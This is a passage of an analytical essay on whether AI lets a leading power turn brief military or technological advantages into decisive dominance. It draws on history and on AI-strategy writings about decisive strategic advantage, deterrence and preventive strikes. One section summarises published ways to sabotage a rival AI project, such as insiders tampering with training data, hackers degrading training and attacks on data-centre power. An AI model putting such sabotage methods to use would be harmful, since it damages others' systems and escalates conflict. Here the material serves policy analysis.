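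Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Any component can interfere with others, and makers discover many of these problems only through testing. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which comes from experience and is hard to write down.

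Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States made Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, in the 1980s. When it later needed more to refurbish warheads, few records survived and almost all the experts had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

Stealing a design is not enough if a rival cannot manufacture the product. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

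AI can lower some of these barriers. Building a modern aircraft requires knowledge of many disciplines, and a good model can give a small team access to much of what people have written about them. It can also explain confusing parts of a stolen design and write software. Gilli and Gilli blame software for most delays in advanced weapons. In 2019 they doubted that AI could substitute for engineers' creativity and intuition. Their view now looks too pessimistic, at least for software, since models can turn a patch into a working exploit without human help.

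Tacit knowledge is harder for AI to supply. AI could infer some of it from test results, but not if nobody kept records. With Fogbank, a model might have suggested better recipes, but a laboratory would still have had to make and test each one. AI does even less to replace precise machine tools, supersonic wind tunnels or experienced workers. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their peak productivity.

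These barriers delay a determined rival but may not stop it. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli said that China's most advanced jet engines still exploded in ground tests. By 2026, China's J-20 stealth fighter was entering service with a Chinese engine that was, on paper, more powerful than the F-22's, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*. That was about 21 years after the F-22 entered service, and the Chinese engine has not yet proved reliable.

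Gilli and Gilli studied the copying of whole weapons, so their argument applies only partly to new ways of using them. A country without stealth aircraft cannot copy a new stealth tactic, but a country that already has them may need only new software and training. A weapon's complexity also protects it less against countermeasures than against copying. Mauro Gilli accepted in the interview that countermeasures are often much cheaper than the weapons they are meant to defeat, though he pointed out that the American B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences.

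### What a total war would change

A rival has the most reason to remove these obstacles in wartime. Steckler argues that a total war against an equally strong enemy would reduce most, but not all, of the barriers to adopting AI in the American armed forces. Political resistance would probably be among the first to disappear. Purchasing rules would follow, as in the Second World War, when the United States took only weeks after Pearl Harbor to set up a board with sweeping powers over industry.

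Military habits would take longer to change. Senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small piloted drones, and later those guided by optical fibre, because they thought the drones too primitive. They relented when the alternative was losing more territory.

Factories and supply chains would remain the hardest problem. Ukraine has been trying for years to do without Chinese drone components and still cannot. Testing would be quicker, but a force that skips too much of it ends up with unreliable equipment. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire.

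Less serious wars do much less to speed up military procurement. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand mines, but waited years for them, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died because of the delay. The United States kept much of its peacetime procurement system because it was not fighting for its survival.

Steckler's forecast is about American forces and is based on interviews and historical examples. The barriers that would remain in the United States might be lower in China, which makes most of the world's drones and many of their parts. War can shorten some delays, but it can lengthen others because a country under heavy attack loses factories, power stations and trained people.

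### The leader has to field things too

The leader faces the same limits, and most of Steckler's evidence is about the country that currently leads in AI. As the earlier calculations showed, slow fielding does more harm to the side whose next step involves more physical work, even when both sides have equally good AI.

A leader can build equipment, install it and train its troops before it first uses a new method. The rival usually starts those steps afterwards, while it is already suffering the effects. The leader's advantage therefore starts later if its own fielding is slow, and lasts longer if the rival's is.

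A rival can do some of this work before it knows what the leader will try. It can buy radios that accept new software, keep spare production lines and stocks of parts, and let junior commanders change tactics without asking permission. These preparations cost money in peacetime and may turn out to be wrong, but they shorten the part of the response that AI helps with least.

Organisations can also change speed during a war. A leader still working under peacetime rules may prepare its first surprise well but take a long time to field the next. A rival fighting for survival has a reason to drop its own rules at once. The rival could then respond much faster to the leader's second or third new use than to its first, even if the AI on both sides stays the same.

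## Whether a short-lived advantage can still be decisive

A rival that responds faster to each surprise is most vulnerable to the first. A leader that knows this may try to win with one blow, before good AI models and hastily rewritten rules have time to help the other side. It may also hope to stay ahead through a long series of small advantages. The argument that short-lived advantages cannot be decisive has to rule out both possibilities, and it rests on four premises:

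- AI speeds up the rival's response, so each advantage ends sooner.
- AI does not cut the time the leader needs to win something lasting by as much.
- When an advantage ends, the leader has to start again, because its gains do not carry over to the next one.
- The leader cannot use one advantage to stop the rival from responding to the next.

If all four are true, each advantage ends before it becomes decisive. The first is well supported for software but less so for physical equipment. There are historical counterexamples to the other three.

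### Two surprise attacks

On the morning of 5 June 1967 Israel sent almost its whole air force against Egypt's air bases, keeping about a dozen fighters to defend its own cities. The pilots flew low over the sea to avoid radar and arrived after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed. They bombed the runways so that nothing could take off, then destroyed the aircraft on the ground. Israeli ground crews could rearm and refuel a returning plane in about ten minutes, so each plane flew far more missions than Egypt expected. In about three hours Israel destroyed nearly 300 of Egypt's roughly 420 combat aircraft. By evening it had also destroyed Jordan's small air force and much of Syria's, and had lost about 20 of its own aircraft.

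The surprise lasted only a few hours, because an air force that knows an attack is coming can scatter its aircraft or get them into the air, but the attack took only a few hours too. It also gave Israel control of the air, a much longer advantage that helped its army reach the Suez Canal within four days. The war ended on 10 June, while Soviet deliveries took about a year to replace most of Egypt's losses. Egypt also built concrete shelters to protect its aircraft from another such attack. AI might have helped Egypt see the attack coming or design the shelters sooner, but it could not have replaced 300 aircraft in a week.

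The air strikes decided the 1967 war but not the wider conflict. Egypt and Syria attacked again in 1973, and Egypt recovered Sinai through a 1979 peace treaty.

The British attack at Cambrai in northern France, on 20 November 1917, also began with a surprise. The army used 476 tanks, 378 of them fighting tanks, and about 1,000 guns. The gunners calculated their aim from maps instead of firing the usual ranging shots, which would have warned the Germans. In places the British advanced about 8 kilometres on the first day, a distance that had taken months in earlier offensives. By nightfall 179 tanks were out of action, nearly two-thirds of them because they had broken down or got stuck, and the British had few fresh troops to continue the advance. The Germans brought in reinforcements and counterattacked on 30 November. A week later the British had lost most of their gains, along with some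 ground they had held before the battle.

The Germans used men, trains and ten days to recover the ground they had lost at Cambrai, and they did not need a countermeasure to the tank to do it. The British method remained usable, and a better-supplied version worked well at Amiens in August 1918. At Cambrai, the British lacked a way to turn one day's success into a gain the Germans could not reverse.

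The two attacks differed mainly in how long the damage lasted. Egypt needed about a year to replace its aircraft, while the German army needed less than three weeks to retake its trenches. A brief advantage is therefore most dangerous when the side that holds it can use it against something scarce and slow to replace.

Software attacks can damage some targets of that kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an attack that switches large numbers of digital thermostats on and off every few minutes. The resulting power surges could burn out transformers, some of which take years to replace. The victim might repair the software flaw in a day and still be short of electricity the following winter.

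An attack like this can succeed against a rival with equally good AI, because the rival's AI helps mostly after the damage is done. But success depends heavily on secrecy beforehand. If the rival finds the flaw first or gets a few hours' warning, the leader may achieve very little.

### What a fixed lead is worth

A short lead could also be decisive because faster progress makes it a larger advantage. If AI makes technology advance ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace. That could be enough to give one side a new generation of weapons instead of slightly better equipment.

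The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, which requires enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. That is a far higher standard than winning a war, and Israel's victory in 1967 came nowhere near it.

Bostrom thought that a single AI project might reach that position if its system improved fast enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. He pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces if it became 1,000 times as productive, and that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave it with a modest share of world output. He agreed that a very fast change could be decisive,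 especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower change could be enough. He began with Christiano's own forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the pace, 30 years of progress takes between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads that long. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30 per cent or more.

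In his example, he equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times as fast for a six-month lead to reach his threshold of 30 years.

A five-year lead has often not been decisive. Germany needed three to five years to match the Dreadnought, and Britain did not use that time to eliminate the German navy. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945. One member of the reading group suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The United States also had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946.

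In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his earlier argument. He had assumed that a project could keep a lead of a fixed number of months while everyone sped up. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival learns 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If both sides then find ideas ten times as fast, the rival can learn those 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

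Kokotajlo compares the two sides to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This comparison fits two projects that each rely entirely on their own discoveries. If the leader instead gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, most of the acceleration comes from a source that speeds up both projects equally. The leader then gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

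Faster progress can therefore affect the leader in two ways. If the rival stays six months behind, the leader has a larger advantage for the same six months. For example, if Chinese models stay about seven months behind American ones while progress accelerates, the gap in ability will widen. But if the leader only keeps the same number of secrets, its advantage is no larger and it has a tenth of the time to use it.

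The fixed-lead argument can hold even if the rival has good AI, provided that the rival stays the same number of months behind. It also depends on the leader keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because people and institutions would still be much the same. He notes that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. He thinks a company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. Stolen ideas also do not always close a gap quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

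In his review, Kokotajlo still considers dominance probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, because spying may not speed up as much as research. He suggests that a single company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of the transition could probably achieve dominance. Christiano had accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. They therefore disagree mainly about whether a company could do the same.

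### Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a much stronger claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 of its tanks in a 100-hour ground campaign and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years, but he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

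At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI improves itself so quickly that those months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. In that case the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, as Christiano's reply to Bostrom did.

The ground war was also only the last part of the campaign. The coalition had spent more than five months assembling its forces and 38 days bombing Iraq. Iraq was under an embargo and could not buy or build what it needed to respond. A rival with comparable AI and its own factories would have used those six months much better. The war freed Kuwait, but it left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

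Hendrycks and colleagues make a more extreme comparison, writing that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Members of KatjaGrace's reading group had already debated that example. One noted that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered an empire, and others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which they were immune. The conquest also took about two years, during which the Aztecs could not breed horses or make steel. It therefore shows what a leader can do with a long-lived advantage that its rival cannot copy.

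Aschenbrenner's claim depends on the rival not having superintelligence, but he doubts that the United States can keep the technology secret. He warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. With a stolen model that could do AI research, China might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

### Chains of brief advantages

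A leader may not need any single advantage to last if the next one arrives before the current one ends. In the earlier model with AI on both sides, each advantage lasted 12 weeks, too short for a result that took 30, but a new one arrived every 6 weeks. If each new method lets the leader continue the same campaign, four in a row cover all 30 weeks. Analysts should then compare the time needed for a lasting result with the length of the unbroken series.

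However, a long series of short-lived advantages is easily broken. If each new advantage has a 90 per cent chance of arriving before the previous one ends, the chance of three successful handovers in a row is 73 per cent, and the chance of ten is 35 per cent. The harm from a gap also depends on the campaign. An army halfway across a river may lose everything if its jamming stops working for a week, whereas a blockade can usually resume.

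Gaps between advantages matter least when the damage accumulates. Suppose the leader holds two advantages at a time on average, and each lets it destroy one aircraft a week more than the rival can replace. The rival loses about 100 aircraft a year. If each advantage lasts 12 weeks instead of 48 but new ones arrive four times as often, the average is still two and the rival's losses are the same. So if AI speeds up both sides equally, it weakens a leader that needs one long advantage but not a leader that is wearing its rival down.

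This exception matters because many wars are contests of attrition. It also gives the rival another way to survive, by replacing its losses faster. In this example, if the rival could build two more aircraft a week, the chain would have no lasting effect, even though the leader always had better methods.

The argument for chains works even if the rival has equally good AI, as long as the leader can field new methods faster than the rival can answer them. It requires less secrecy than the fixed-lead argument, because each method needs to stay secret only until its first use. Under the fixed-lead argument, the leader must protect a whole body of research for months or years.

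In a more ambitious version of this argument, a leader uses AI to improve its AI until rivals can no longer catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this part of the "dominance doctrine".

This overlooks the fact, illustrated by Kokotajlo's cars, that a rival following the same path six months later stays six months behind, however steep the path becomes. The gap in ability can still widen greatly. A six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable if ability doubles every three months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. But the lead in months grows only if the leader has an additional advantage, such as more chips, or can slow the rival down. The doctrine also assumes that the rival cannot steal the leader's models or train its own models on their outputs.

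Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a country could pull away gradually. The losing side would see this coming and have time to spy or attack. Gradual improvements also tend to spread between countries, and a state can stay competitive without being first to each one. Their objection is stronger against a lead that takes years to build than against one that appears in weeks.

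### Disabling the rival's response

The leader could also use its first advantage to make its later ones last longer. Suppose the rival normally needs 12 weeks to answer a new method, and the leader's first attack disrupts the rival's laboratories and command networks for 20 weeks. If the rival can make no progress during that time, the leader's next method will last 32 weeks, just longer than the 30 it needs for a decisive advantage in the earlier example.

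In several forecasts, the leader uses a temporary advantage to keep rivals from catching up. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the winner makes its position permanent by using threats or force to stop every other AI programme.

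Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to disable an AI project. Insiders could tamper with a model or its training data, and hackers could quietly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. Training runs often produce unexpected results anyway, so the victim might take months to suspect sabotage. Hackers could also attack a data centre's cooling and power, or a missile could destroy the building.

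However, destroying data centres would not stop every response, because some, such as flying drones higher, need no AI. A rival could keep copies of a downloaded model on computers scattered across the country, and a small model may be enough to analyse a radar recording. An attack on AI research would harm a rival most if it was about to train a much better system, and least if it needed a countermeasure within days and already had the tools to find one.

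The leader has to know where the rival's engineers and computers are, and strike before the rival moves or duplicates them. It also has to expect retaliation. Israel could attack Egypt's air bases in 1967 because Egypt had no other force that could do unbearable damage in return. If the rival had nuclear forces, the leader would have to disable them too.

### Nuclear forces that survive

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to produce an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military power, because otherwise other states could keep up or interfere. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They argue that anyone who wants to race for superintelligence on these grounds has to assume both conditions will be met, but they do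 not argue that either will be.

Aschenbrenner does assume that the second could be met. He suggests that better sensors could locate even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also argues that AI-assisted research could make a disabling strike practical. Pimpale's standard for such a strike is that it destroys almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, leaving too little to deter the attacker.

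That standard is very hard to meet with confidence. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need 99.99 per cent reliability against each. An attacker willing to lose a city or two could accept lower reliability, but few governments would accept such losses.

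The guests in an interview by Luisa Rodriguez stress that nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target. A country might believe its attack would be 95 per cent effective but have no way to check. They think AI could increase a country's capabilities without making it nearly certain of success. They suggest that cyberattacks may be the most plausible route, because a command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from most weapons but still depends on networks to reach its forces. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise allows for a "wonder weapon" that could disable an enemy's command systems. A single flaw in those systems would also mean that launchers no longer survive or fail independently.

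Another weakness of nuclear forces is that they change very slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Equal access to AI would help a country find a flaw in its submarines but not rebuild them. If AI revealed a way to defeat such a system, the attacker's advantage might therefore last for years, even if the victim understood the problem at once.

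In their paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many means of retaliation that do not share the same weaknesses. The United States has already developed some that it chose not to deploy. An attacker would then need several secret methods to work on the same day. If each of three had an 80 per cent chance of working, all three would succeed about half the time. But building new means of retaliation could start another arms race.

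Many contests would leave nuclear forces untouched. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its opponents while leaving that balance intact. A new cyberweapon or generation of drones might give a country subnuclear dominance. A short advantage could then decide a war over an island, for instance, while both sides could still destroy each other's cities. The loser would have to accept defeat or threaten nuclear war.

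### What a leader can build in time

A lead of a few months leaves little time for manufacturing. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to automate factories as well as research, and economic growth to reach tens of per cent a year. He writes that the leading economy would far outgrow those behind it within a decade at most.

Faster economic growth could plausibly give a country a decisive advantage over a decade, but much less plausibly over a few months. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year takes more than two and a half years to double, and a six-month head start at that rate yields only 14 per cent more output. After ten years, the economy would be almost 14 times its original size, compared with 1.6 times for a rival growing at 5 per cent, but the rival would also have had ten years to obtain the same technology.

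The new factories and data centres would also be targets. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It might also be impossible to expand later, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A leader that waited until its project was fully protected would probably lose its lead during construction.

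A short lead is therefore most useful for attacks that need little new production, such as cyberattacks. Industrial limits do not protect a country against such an attack, but they make it harder for the attacker to follow up. A country that disabled its enemy's air defences with a cyberattack would still need enough aircraft and bombs to exploit the opening, and enough troops if it meant to take territory.

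### A rival that sees the lead coming

A rival that expects to lose everything may attack first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing for superintelligence faces a dilemma, because its rivals may keep up with the project if they can spy on it and may attack it if they can't. Generous and colleagues also warn that a gap of a few months could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

According to Katzke and Futerman, the racing country can avoid a serious risk of war only under three conditions, any one of which would be enough. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race them. It might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely because a large project needs so much power, equipment and staff. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the leader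 would have little time for safety. They also cite a series of war games about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly went to war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each power knows the others will sabotage any project that might let it dominate them, so none openly attempts one. Deterrence works only if states can detect a dangerous project, tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI, and sabotage it without starting a larger war.

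Governments have considered preventive attacks before. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel struck first in 1967, after Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Fear of a rival's growing strength is more likely to lead to war when leaders think they will lose their last chance to act if they wait.

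A rival that can respond quickly has less reason to attack. Suppose it rates the harm it would suffer from being dominated at 100 points and from launching a preventive attack at 30, and judges that the attack would certainly work. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 30 per cent. It may put the chance well below that if it expects to counter most new methods within weeks, but even a small lead may provoke it to attack if it believes that one missed breakthrough could make it permanently helpless.

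A rival can also detect a large AI project more easily than it can learn what the project is used for. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or searching for flaws in a missile-warning system. Pre-emption is therefore a more plausible response to a visible race for much better AI than to a particular new military use. The leader could calm its rival by revealing more about its work, but a surprise attack like Israel's depends on secrecy.
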